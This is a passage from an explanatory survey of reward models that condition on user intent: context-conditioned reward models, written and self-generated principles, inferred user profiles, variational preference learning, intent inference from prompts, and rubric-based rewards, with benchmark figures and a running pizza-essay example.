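The 98.5% overstates how well the skill carries over, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the training and test records by the same procedure. Multifaceted Bench is a harder test, since another team built it from a separate collection of system prompts. Fine-tuning raised accuracy there from 67.9% to 78.7%, compared with 64.0% for GPT-4 Turbo. Broader contexts also helped less. When one user profile had to cover every prompt, the fine-tuned model agreed with GPT-4 Turbo's labels for that profile 80.3% of the time on average.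 (Such a profile can also be inferred from a handful of the user's choices.)

The gains were smaller on ordinary preference data. Adding context raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 88.7% to 91.9% on HHH, a set of human preferences about helpful, honest and harmless answers, and from 83.8% to 87.1% on RewardBench. Pitis and colleagues wrote those contexts themselves, knowing what each part of the data was meant to test. For Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, GPT-4 inferred a context from the prompt and the two responses. Accuracy rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%, and the model without the special fine-tuning did slightly better, at 79.3%.

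When GPT-4 saw which response the user had preferred before writing the context, the fine-tuned model reached 90.9%. That figure is best read as a ceiling, since a context written this way can reveal the preferred response. Still, the gap between 78.1% and 90.9% suggests that performance depends heavily on getting the context right, as we would expect from the bound.

### Instructions that go against ordinary quality

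Pitis and colleagues also tried two deliberately strange contexts. The nonsense instruction called for a response that made no sense and a random rating, so a model that followed it would agree with the original labels half the time. The negative instruction called for examples of bad answers and higher ratings for poor responses, which should push agreement well below half.

| Model | Nonsense, Chatbot Arena | Nonsense, Preference Bench | Negative, Chatbot Arena | Negative, Preference Bench |
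|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2 (7B) | 68.5% | 87.6% | 61.8% | 71.1% |
| Mistral reward model before fine-tuning | 66.7% | 80.8% | 64.8% | 50.5% |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 53.5% | 54.2% | 51.8% | 29.3% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 45.2% | 28.9% | 35.2% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 49.8% | 49.3% | 39.3% | 30.9% |

Prometheus-2, a model trained to grade against written criteria, still mostly picked the ordinary winner on Preference Bench when told to rate at random. Fine-tuning on reversed preferences helped the Mistral model a great deal but did not fix the problem. Its accuracy on Chatbot Arena without any instruction was 77.2%, so a complete reversal would have lowered agreement to 22.8%, but agreement fell only to 51.8%.

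Almost all users want a chatbot to make sense, but a user with an unusual taste often needs the reward model to give no weight to something most people like, such as thoroughness or a friendly tone. Suppose a detailed answer has a general advantage of 2 points over a short one, and a request for brevity shifts the scores by 1.5 points toward the short one. The detailed answer still wins by half a point, so a reward model conditioned on intent can still be biased toward the majority's taste.

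These results are from 2024, and the scores of Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo are now out of date. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. The researchers took 1,000 medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians and reversed the meaning of a criterion, which should turn a pass into a fail or a fail into a pass. Qwen's verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases for responses by Google's Gemma and 32.2% for responses by Llama. But Qwen was bad at grading in general, since its verdict changed only 37.7% of the time when the researchers kept the criterion and replaced a response written to satisfy it with one written to violate it. Some of the failures may also be due to flaws in the reversed criteria, which another small model wrote.

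The closest evidence for more recent models comes from *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven judges, including GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. The researchers kept the criteria the same but reversed the rating scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. A judge that follows the written scale should reach the same verdict once its scores are converted back. Judges don't always repeat their own scores, so the researchers compared agreement across the two scales with agreement between two identical runs.

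On a set of news summaries, reversing the scale lowered GPT-5.4's agreement with itself from 86.2% to 81.9%, and Gemma 4's from 97.7% to 80.8%. The drops were larger on a ten-point scale, from 74.4% to 58.9% for GPT-5.4 and from 95.6% to 62.3% for Gemma 4. Agreement fell by more than the two percentage points that Kim and colleagues allowed for noise in 30 of the 35 combinations of judge and dataset. This test is milder than the nonsense instruction because it changes the notation but not the goal. It also counts a one-point shift as a disagreement. But it shows that recent judges still depart from a written instruction when it conflicts with a familiar convention.

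A reward model can learn to follow a full reversal of preferences. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a model that takes example comparisons as context instead of words. When the examples favoured more harmful or dishonest responses, the model picked those responses with up to 89% accuracy, and it followed the reversed preference more closely with more examples. Conventional reward models could not adapt because training had fixed their scores. Questions of fact still need separate handling, since a reward model this flexible can favour a false answer as easily as a blunt one.

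### Reading written principles

Later work mostly gives the reward model a principle, a written statement of what makes a response good. A principle is a kind of context, but someone has already translated the user's aim into a standard for grading. Given only "I'm writing for a nutrition class," the reward model has to infer a standard such as "Prefer verified nutritional facts," which a principle would supply.

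*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model of this type. It reads a principle, a prompt and a list of candidate responses, writes out some reasoning, and then scores and ranks the responses. The researchers wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and used 150 for training. Four large language models ranked the candidate responses under each principle, and an algorithm kept the orderings that enough of them agreed on. This produced about 4,000 training examples, equivalent to 173,000 pairwise comparisons.

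RewardAnything learned from these rankings by reinforcement learning. Most of its reward was for matching the agreed ranking, with a larger penalty for misordering responses that were far apart in quality. If the agreed scores are 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two responses lowers the reward more than swapping the last two. The remaining 15% of the reward was for a complete and consistent output format.

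The other 50 principles went into a benchmark called RABench. Ten language models wrote responses meant to follow each principle, the same four judges ranked them, and two people checked every ranking. The 1,002 rankings that both people accepted yield 31,806 comparisons.

| Model | Accuracy on RABench |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, the model it was built on | 71.3% |
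| RewardAnything trained and tested without principles | 67.4% |

A small model thus came close to GPT-4.1 on principles it wasn't trained on. Without the reasoning, its accuracy fell to 73.9%. But GPT-4.1 was one of the four judges that supplied the labels, both for the benchmark and for RewardAnything's training, so both models share some of the biases in the benchmark's labels. The last row of the table also shows that two-thirds of the comparisons, well above 50%, can be decided without any principle, presumably because some responses are better whatever the principle is. Unlike the reversal data, RABench therefore measures both a model's general sense of response quality and its attention to the principle.

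Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, took their principles from people. They started from written feedback by more than 7,000 annotators and had a language model extract points such as "code readability: no". Their reward model then answers one question, whether a response satisfies a given principle, and the reward is

$$r(x,z,y) = \ln P(\text{yes} \mid x,z,y) - \ln P(\text{no} \mid x,z,y)$$

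If the model gives "yes" a probability of 90% and "no" a probability of 10%, the reward is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. Computing the reward this way takes a single word of output, whereas RewardAnything writes a long passage of reasoning first.

To remove mistakes, Wang and colleagues kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same response had raised something similar. This reduced 1.2 million extracted principles to about 100,000. It also removed complaints that only one annotator had, which is sensible when cleaning data about accuracy but makes the data less useful for learning about minority tastes.

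They tested the models on PrincipleBench, a set of 487 comparisons with labels that three human annotators all agreed on. Their model scored 91.6% and RewardAnything 73.5%. Part of that difference is due to the order of presentation. RewardAnything is given the responses side by side, and such models get credit only when they pick the right response in both orders. On another benchmark, JudgeBench, RewardAnything was right 77.1% of the time when the better response came first and 65.1% when it came second.

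The more telling comparison is with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on similar data, which scored 89.5% without being given a principle. The seven principles in PrincipleBench concern qualities that nearly everyone wants, such as accuracy, relevance and avoiding repetition, so a pooled reward model already scores them highly. A high score on the benchmark is therefore good evidence that a model recognises those qualities, but weak evidence that it would change its ranking for a user who wants something unusual. The reversal data tests this directly.

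Even a model that interprets principles perfectly may have to fill in what they leave out. If a user asks for answers that are both safe and concise, and one response is safer while the other is shorter, the better response depends on how much weight safety and concision each get. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) treats criteria as supporting a verdict only if every weighting they permit gives the same winner. The criteria in this example support no verdict, yet a judge will usually give one, and it may match what a human evaluator would have said. The judge has then supplied part of the intent itself, and neither the user nor the developer can see that it did. Consistent with this, Yu and colleagues found that principles with clear priorities and structured rules generally worked better.

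### Principles that the reward model writes itself

If nobody supplies a principle, the reward model can write its own. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, first tests whether this helps. It compares a model's accuracy with no principles, with principles the model wrote for the case at hand, and with principles from GPT-4o, filtered to keep only those that had led GPT-4o to the correct answer.

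| Model and test set | No principles | Its own principles | Filtered principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, difficult chat comparisons | 76.1% | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o, instruction following | 56.0% | 55.6% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B, difficult chat comparisons | 59.1% | 64.0% | 68.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B, instruction following | 56.1% | 55.8% | 57.3% |

Self-written principles helped in only one of the four cases, while the filtered ones helped in all of them. But the filter used the correct labels, which a reward model doesn't have in practice. The filtered results therefore show how much a good principle helps, but the filter can't be used to find one in practice. The same limit applies to the contexts that GPT-4 wrote after seeing the user's choice.

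DeepSeek's researchers then trained a model to write better principles. DeepSeek-GRM, based on Gemma 2 27B, reads the prompt and the candidate responses, writes principles, and uses them to criticise each response and score it from 1 to 10. During reinforcement learning, it earned 1 point when its scores identified the correct response and lost 1 point otherwise. It averaged 69.9% across several reward-model benchmarks, compared with 67.5% for a version that wrote no principles. Sampling 32 sets of principles and adding up the scores raised the average to 71.0%, and using a second model to discard poor samples raised it to 72.8%.

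These principles make a reward model more accurate at identifying a single correct answer. The training data contained one preferred response for each prompt, so the model learned to write principles that lead to that response, whoever is asking. Wang and colleagues point out that users of such models can't specify their own principles. In terms of the error bound, DeepSeek-GRM gets better at inferring the context that the annotators had in mind, which doesn't help a student with a different purpose.

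### From the reward model to the policy

Developers have since used reward models that follow principles to train released models. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes using one to guide the policy's behaviour on matters such as safety and what the model says about its own identity. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a larger version compares two responses by written principles when it has them, and by general helpfulness and quality otherwise. Given several principles, it scores the responses on each one before scoring them overall, and only the overall scores count as reward. NVIDIA says it chose this design so that the team can correct a weakness between rounds of training by changing the principles, without retraining the reward model. *AdaPRA* (2026) extends the approach to AI agents working on long data-science tasks, with a judge that can revise the criteria it receives.

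The benefit to an individual user depends on whether the policy receives the context as well as the prompt. In the pizza essay example, the true gaps are 2 for the nutrition student and −3 for the business student. If the starting model writes each essay half the time and $\tau = 1$, then by the solution given earlier, a policy that receives the context writes the nutrition essay for the nutrition student 88% of the time and the business essay for the business student 95% of the time. If only the reward model receives the context, the policy can at best maximise the average reward over contexts. The average gap is 0.5, so the policy writes the nutrition essay 62% of the time for both students, and the business student gets the right essay only 38% of the time.

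Wang and colleagues gave the principle only to the reward model. When they trained the open model Qwen3-32B with this reward model, its score on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult requests, rose from 44.0 to 55.6. Training with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model raised the score only to 47.5. This is good evidence that principles can produce a better general-purpose policy, but the experiment didn't test whether the policy adapts to different users.

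Yu and colleagues used the same principle for every prompt when training Qwen3-8B, so the policy didn't need it as input. Under that principle, the model should refuse harmful requests gently, suggest alternatives and avoid refusing safe requests. After training on 2,000 prompts with no preference data, the model refused slightly fewer safe requests and still refused most unsafe ones, and more of its refusals of unsafe requests were constructive. The principle expressed the developer's intent, as do the principles about safety and identity that NVIDIA's team writes.

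## How can intent be inferred when the user does not state it?

Most requests to a chatbot don't fully state the user's intent. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o classify 3,580 queries from five datasets used to compare language models. It labelled 76% of them open-ended, 19% subjective and 18% incomplete, with some queries getting several labels. Three language models then judged whether each query needed more context, and all three agreed that just over half (1,881) did. A system that receives such a query can ask the user, guess from the evidence it has, or give a default answer.

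### Asking, guessing and falling back on a default

Suppose again that 70% of the students who request the pizza essay are in the nutrition class and 30% are entering the business competition. Getting the wrong essay lowers a nutrition student's utility by 2 points and a business student's by 3.

| Approach | Nutrition students who get the wrong essay | Business students who get the wrong essay | Average loss |
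|---|---|---|---|
| Always write the nutrition essay | 0% | 100% | 0.90 |
| Guess from a cue that is right 80% of the time | 20% | 20% | 0.46 |
| Ask every student | 0% | 0% | The cost of answering |

With a cue this good, asking is worthwhile on average only if answering lowers each student's satisfaction by less than 0.46 points. Without a cue, the limit is 0.9. But if only 5% of students were entering the competition, the default would lower average satisfaction by only 0.15 points. A question that lowered everyone's satisfaction by 0.2 points would then make the average worse, although each business student still loses 3 points without it. A developer who maximises average satisfaction therefore has less reason to ask as the minority gets smaller.

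When the evidence is weak, the best choice is also the default. If the cue is right only 60% of the time, then out of 100 students it points to the competition for 18 business students and 28 nutrition students. Giving all 46 the nutrition essay loses 54 points, and giving them the business essay loses 56. The nutrition essay is therefore the better choice whatever the cue indicates, so the business students are no better off than if the system had ignored the cue.

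Models' default answers seem to suit some users better than others. Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o answer queries without context, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated how relevant the answers would be to different kinds of people. The ratings were higher for users from Western cultures, people with middle or high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. Human ratings correlated moderately with Gemini's for age (0.65) and culture (0.53) but only weakly for income (0.28), so the income result is less reliable. *LUCid* (2026) found a similar pattern with questions whose answers depend on location. Without information about the user, most answers assumed a Western setting, though the models could have asked or pointed out the ambiguity.

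*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) suggests that stating the context can change this. The tested model's default answers to survey questions were closest to opinion in countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia. Naming another country in the prompt moved the answers towards opinion there, but asking in Russian did not move them towards Russian opinion. All three studies tested finished chatbots, so the chatbots' defaults may come from the original training text as well as from pooled rewards.

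Asking the user would avoid these assumptions, but a system can generate far more questions than a user would want to answer. For "Is coffee good for you?", a useful question is whether the user has hypertension. Malaviya and colleagues' models generated about nine such questions per query, and human annotators considered roughly 76% of them important.

The answers also affected which response people preferred. Without context, human evaluators favoured Gemini 1.5 Flash over GPT-4o by 49% to 40%. When both the models and the evaluators saw a set of answers, GPT-4o won by 53% to 33%. Agreement between evaluators also rose by 3 to 9 percentage points, depending on the pair of models, but only the largest increase was statistically significant. Because GPT-4o chose the answers, the study shows that clarification can matter a great deal but doesn't measure how many questions real users would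 tolerate.

### Writing a profile from past choices

A user's past choices between responses are evidence of their tastes, even if the user has never described them. Pitis and colleagues tested whether a language model could turn a few such choices into a written profile. GPT-4 Turbo first invented five users and labelled the reversal dataset as each of them would. It then wrote a profile to explain a sample of between 2 and 32 of one user's choices. Finally, the fine-tuned reward model used this profile to predict the user's choices on new prompts.

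| User | No profile | Profile from 2 choices | From 8 | From 32 | True profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all five | 52.8% | 63.7% | 69.6% | 76.2% | 80.3% |
| User 3 | 31.3% | 55.5% | 66.9% | 76.4% | 81.5% |
| User 5 | 53.0% | 57.1% | 60.1% | 60.5% | 67.2% |

On average, two choices provided 40% of the benefit of the true profile, and 32 choices provided 85%. User 3 gained the most. Without a profile, the reward model agreed with this user only 31.3% of the time, well below chance, so its default rankings were usually the reverse of theirs. User 5 gained much less, and the model predicted their choices poorly even with the true profile.

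Real users would probably be harder to profile. GPT-4 wrote the original profiles, made the choices and inferred the new profiles, so it was partly recovering its own way of describing people. Each choice in the reversal dataset is also unusually informative, whereas a real user's history includes careless choices and many comparisons where almost everyone would choose the same response.

### Encoding past choices as a vector

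Variational preference learning (VPL) summarises a user's choices as a list of numbers instead of a description. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* to infer hidden context. The only extra information VPL needs is which comparisons came from the same person.

An encoder network reads a set $D_h$ of comparisons by user $h$ and outputs a mean and a variance for each number in the list. These define a bell-shaped distribution $q_\psi(v \mid D_h)$ over possible vectors $v$, which is wide when the choices leave the user's tastes uncertain. The method draws a vector from this distribution and gives it to the reward model along with the prompt and response. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

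$$\mathbb{E}_h\Big[\mathbb{E}_{v \sim q_\psi(v \mid D_h)}\big[\ln \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,v,y_w) - r_\phi(x,v,y_l)\big)\big] - \kappa\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q_\psi(v \mid D_h)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)\Big]$$

where $y_w$ is the response the user preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry objective, now with a vector for each user. The second, weighted by $\kappa$, pulls every user's distribution towards the same standard bell curve. A user's vector therefore moves away from the common centre only if this improves predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

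Comparisons don't determine the scale of each user's rewards, which is a problem when one policy has to serve all users. Poddar and colleagues solve this by replacing the raw reward with the average probability that the user would prefer a response to the alternatives. This is a Borda count for a single user, so it lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't directly depend on other users' preferences. They tested it by training policies for simulated robots, but their language experiments measured only the reward model's accuracy.

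The encoder's uncertainty also helps choose what to ask. A low-income student's choice between the grant answer and the other content would reveal far more about whether they need grant information than their choice between two greetings. In the robot simulations, picking the most informative comparisons gave the same performance with half as many questions.

When a user's choices carry no information about their preferences, VPL predicts what the majority prefers. Poddar and colleagues flipped some of the users' answers at random. VPL was still more accurate than the pooled reward model when 25% of the answers were wrong, but the two were equally accurate at 50%, when the answers were only noise.

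*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that VPL can learn to give every user the same vector even when users' choices are informative, a failure called posterior collapse. This reduces the KL penalty to zero, and a powerful reward model can still predict many choices from the text alone. On a dataset with four types of simulated user, VPL collapsed at every value of $\kappa$ tested and was no more accurate than a pooled model.

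Kim and Kim diagnosed the collapse by reversing all of a user's choices. A working encoder then produced roughly the negative of the user's original vector, while a collapsed encoder's output did not change. They then trained the encoder to negate the vector when choices were reversed, which prevented collapse in all their tests. *VISTA* (2026), which infers users' values from a few survey answers, has since adopted the same remedy. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) also reports collapse in two simulated control tasks, but its encoder failed in a different way, by starting to produce undefined numbers.

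### Learning a new person's reward from examples

A third approach puts the user's past choices into the reward model's input. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) trains a transformer on the choices of many people. Given example choices by someone new, the transformer predicts that person's next choice without any change to its parameters. The method is meant to work even for people unlike anyone in the training data.

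Sun and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer can fail to infer a person's preferences from examples of their choices, even with unlimited examples. They assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of features. To estimate the weights, the transformer takes the difference in features between the two options in each example, with the sign set by which one the person chose. It then averages these differences and applies a fixed linear map to the result.

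For example, suppose someone gives a weight of 4 to sources and 1 to brevity. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they choose a response with one more unit of sources 98% of the time, and one with one more unit of brevity 73% of the time. Counting choices for and against as $+1$ and $-1$ gives averages of 0.96 and 0.46, so a fourfold difference in weights becomes only about a twofold difference in averages.

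The person prefers a response with one more unit of sources to one with three more units of brevity, by 4 to 3. If the linear map treats the two features alike, the transformer scores the briefer response higher, by 1.39 to 0.96.

The remedy is to record how long each choice takes. In a standard psychological model of decisions, people choose faster when their preference is stronger, and the reward difference is

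$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{choice}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{response time}]}$$

in suitable units. For sources, the average choice is 0.96 and the average time is 0.12, which gives back the weight of 4. For brevity, 0.46 and 0.23 give back 1.

Sun and colleagues' proof doesn't establish their conclusion that choices alone can never be enough. In the example, the log-odds of 98% and 73% are about 4 and 1, so the weights can be recovered from the choices. The simplified transformer can't recover them because its map is linear.

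GPT-2, a real transformer, had similar trouble with simulated people, though. Its accuracy fell from 92.5% for familiar types of person to 69.4% for a new type. With response times, accuracy was 90.5% for the familiar types and 87.5% for the new one. In a study where 42 people chose between pairs of foods, response times raised accuracy for unfamiliar participants from 63.1% to 70.5%, given 16 examples. But the model also received each participant's own ratings of the foods, and no comparable ratings exist for most chatbot responses. People also need time to read two essays before choosing between them, so a slow choice may reflect a long essay instead of a weak preference.

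### Inferring intent from the prompt alone

A new user has no past choices, but the prompt may contain clues. Wang, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *A-IPO*, extend direct preference optimisation with a module that infers intent from these clues. A language model breaks the prompt into smaller questions, and the system adds relevant facts from Wikipedia after checking them. A classifier then assigns probabilities to a fixed list of intents, and the policy receives the result along with the prompt. The reward becomes

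$$r'(x,y,\mathcal{I}) = r(x,y,\mathcal{I}) + \lambda\,\text{sim}(y,\mathcal{I})$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the inferred intent and $\text{sim}$ measures how similar the response is to it. Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$, and the preferred response has a similarity of 0.8 while the other has 0.4. The extra term adds 0.2 to the log-odds, which turns an even chance of preferring the right response into 55%. If the classifier picks the wrong intent and the similarities are reversed, the chance falls to 45%. Wang and colleagues prove that the term widens the gap in favour of the preferred response, but only when that response is closer to the inferred intent.

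A-IPO's main benchmark, REAL-PREF, has 7,303 examples on topics such as food, religion and health. With GPT-2 Large as the policy, A-IPO beat the reference answers 68.1% of the time, compared with 58.6% for ordinary direct preference optimisation. Replacing the inferred intent with a fixed average lowered A-IPO's win rate to 58.4%, so nearly all of the gain depended on having the right intent.

But GPT-4 wrote these examples from a given intent. It was instructed to plant clues in the question, then write one answer that respected the intent and another that ignored or contradicted it. GPT-4 also judged the results. Human annotators checked the data, but the classifier's 92% accuracy still mainly shows that it can find clues another model planted. Real prompts like the pizza request may contain no such clues.

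A second benchmark uses American survey data and labels the most popular answer as preferred. A high score therefore shows agreement with the majority, the bias A-IPO was meant to correct. A third adds an irrelevant question to each prompt, such as whether elephants fly, and tests whether the model still does the main task. The user's intent is clear in these prompts, so the benchmark measures resistance to distraction.

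### Stereotypes and corrections

The main objection to inferring intent is that it can amount to stereotyping. One of Wang and colleagues' examples is a question about which drink most likely caused Ali Khalid's fatty liver disease. They criticise ordinary training for missing the cultural context, and they prompt a language model to list possible attributes based on the name, including "Muslim" and "Middle-East". But a man's name is very poor evidence of what he drank. A later prompt tells the model not to assert someone's religion or behaviour from a name alone, and to give medical evidence priority over cultural assumptions. In their ethics statement, they also warn that wrong inferences could amplify stereotypes.

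Inferring intent from a cue that is usually right can still be unfair to some people. If 80% of people with a certain background want one kind of answer, a system that relies on background gives the other 20% the wrong answer every time. Past choices are better evidence because they come from the individual, but a profile based on only two choices may still rely heavily on assumptions about similar people.

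Defenders of inference can reply that a system could show users its assumptions and let them correct any that are wrong. Pitis and colleagues argue for making contextual assumptions explicit, and a written profile makes this easy. A user can delete "prefers simple explanations" from a profile but can't tell which number in a VPL vector to change. For a single request, the chatbot could begin by saying it has assumed the essay is for a nutrition class. The business student could then correct it in a few words, and the nutrition student would not have to answer a question.

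This works only if users notice the assumption and bother to correct it, and the profile experiment had no real users who could do so. Users also can't correct the assumption while the policy is being trained, so if the inferred intent is wrong, the policy is rewarded for serving an intent the user didn't have.

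## How does a rubric turn a stated goal into a reward?

A rubric splits a goal into criteria that a judge can check one at a time. The developer first obtains a list of weighted criteria for a prompt. The policy then writes several responses, and the judge marks each criterion as met or unmet for each response. The developer combines each response's verdicts into a single reward and trains the policy on it.

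The usual way to combine the verdicts is a weighted sum. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write it as

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight puts all prompts on the same scale, however many criteria they have. A maths problem with a known answer is the special case of a rubric with one criterion, that the final answer is correct. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives essentially the same sum as the standard form a year later.

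### One request, two rubrics

Suppose the student who wants an essay on pineapple pizza says it is for a nutrition class. A rubric for that goal might have one critical criterion worth 5 points and three lesser ones.

| Criterion for the nutrition class | Points | Nutrition essay | Business essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports its case with accurate nutritional facts | 5 | Met | Unmet |
| Has five paragraphs and a clear thesis | 3 | Met | Met |
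| Admits a nutritional drawback, such as sugar | 2 | Unmet | Unmet |
| Explains technical terms in plain words | 2 | Met | Met |
| **Reward** | 12 | 10/12 = 0.83 | 5/12 = 0.42 |

The second student, who is entering the business competition, needs other criteria. The essays are the same as before.

| Criterion for the business competition | Points | Nutrition essay | Business essay |
|---|---|---|---|
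| Supports its case with sales or market evidence | 5 | Unmet | Met |
| Has five paragraphs and a clear thesis | 3 | Met | Met |
| Explains how a restaurant would obtain the ingredients | 2 | Unmet | Met |
| Answers customers who dislike the topping | 2 | Unmet | Unmet |
| **Reward** | 12 | 3/12 = 0.25 | 10/12 = 0.83 |

The essays swap places in the ranking, and a student who thinks the point about sugar is irrelevant can delete that criterion. As with other rewards that depend on intent, each student benefits only if the policy receives the goal as well as the request.

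Most of the experiments below train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. Under the nutrition rubric, the two essays' rewards average 0.625, so training reinforces the nutrition essay and discourages the other. The criterion about paragraphs and thesis adds 0.25 to both rewards, so it cancels out. A criterion that every response in the group meets doesn't affect which responses training reinforces, however many points it carries.

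### Adding up verdicts or asking for one grade

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric, with each criterion labeled by importance, and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. *Autorubric* (2026) adopts a similar distinction from education research between analytic rubrics, which score each criterion separately, and holistic rubrics, which assign a single overall score.

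If the judge gives a single grade, nobody has to choose numerical weights, and the judge can consider how the criteria interact. In a weighted sum, points from some criteria can make up for failing others at a fixed rate. In the nutrition rubric, the three lesser criteria are worth 7 points together, so an essay that meets all three but has no accurate nutritional facts outscores one that has the facts and meets none of the three. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) addresses this by grouping criteria and giving credit only when a response meets every criterion in a group.

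A single grade hides the trade-offs, though, and the judge may make them by a rule that nobody chose. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* tested this directly by telling six open-weight models which of two responses was better on each criterion, so the models had no text to misread. The instructions were to pick a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and not to count criteria. In 1,345 pairs, each response was better on at least one criterion, so the models should not have picked a winner, but they did in between 9% and 81% of those pairs. When a model chose the same response in both orders of presentation, it always chose the one that was better on more criteria.

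When models could reason before answering, these mistakes fell to 2 in 9,720 judgements. But reasoning can't tell a model how to trade off criteria if nobody stated it. When GPT-6.1-sol judged ordinary responses using a rubric with no rule for conflicts, it picked a winner without stating the assumption behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 cases. Two users who have the same criteria but rank them differently might then get the same winner.

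### The first training experiments

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained policies for medicine and science on about 20,000 prompts in each field. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the scientific ones, both working from a reference answer to each prompt. The models labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers converted these labels into weights of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively, for the weighted sum.

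The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. The baseline was a policy trained on the same judge's ratings from 1 to 10, without a rubric. The policy trained on whole-rubric grades achieved relative gains over this baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written criteria, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Whole-rubric grades worked best overall, ahead of the weighted sum. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as concision and correctness, did worse than criteria written for each prompt.

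A smaller experiment on HealthBench compared sources of criteria. All the rubric rewards here are whole-rubric grades.

| Reward used in training | Score on 1,000 held-out prompts |
|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
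| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

The rubric and the reference answer each helped, and the policy did best with both. Labeling the criteria by importance made surprisingly little difference, with a score of 38.8% without the labels and 37.2% with the full rubrics. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. The labels may have mattered little because most medical criteria describe things that any good answer should include. Importance weights should matter more when users want different things from the same answer.

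The HealthBench gains call for some caution because GPT-4o-mini graded the responses in both training and testing. The policy may have partly learned what that judge scores highly. GPQA-Diamond has fixed correct answers, so the smaller gain there is more reliable.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) takes its criteria from the user's instruction, which is closer to stated intent. The researchers started with 130,000 instructions that users had sent to chatbots. Small models answered each one with varying success, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, listed the ways a response could fail. It wrote these as yes-or-no questions and rated each one's importance from 0 to 100.

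The same large model then scored two responses to each instruction, rating each response from 0 to 100 on every question 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores. For questions that code can check exactly, such as whether a text contains three commas, they also included the result of a short program in the average. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question, and used direct preference optimisation to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the higher-scoring response.

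| Benchmark | Before training | Same judge, no checklist | Skywork reward model | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 75.2 | 76.0 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 28.8 | 44.8 | 36.2 |

Comparing against the same judge without a checklist isolates the effect of the checklist, which helped on all five benchmarks. In one example, the judge graded Spanish translations of a greeting. Without the checklist, it gave 100 to both a correct translation and a string of nonsense in several languages. With the checklist, it gave them 95 and 0.

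The comparison with Skywork, a leading conventional reward model, supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. The checklist did better on the first three benchmarks, which test whether a response obeys explicit constraints. Skywork did better on the other two, which use more general requests, and its lead on AlpacaEval was wide. It was also better at predicting which response people preferred.

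The result most relevant to stated intent is on FollowBench's content constraints, which narrow the acceptable answers to an open question, for example by asking that a forecast of interest rates consider inflation. The share of these requests where the policy met every constraint rose from 60.0% to 66.4%, while training with Skywork lowered it to 52.8%. Grading took a lot of compute, about four days on eight H100 GPUs, but using five scores per question kept much of the benefit in less than half the time.

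### Weighting criteria by what they reveal

Later work has changed how developers combine the verdicts. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., 2026) found that between 52% and 81% of criteria got the same verdict for every response in a group. Like the criterion about paragraphs and thesis, these add the same amount to every response's weighted sum, so they don't affect how the responses compare. Two other methods from 2026, POW3R and DIVA, keep the sum but give more weight to criteria on which the current responses differ.

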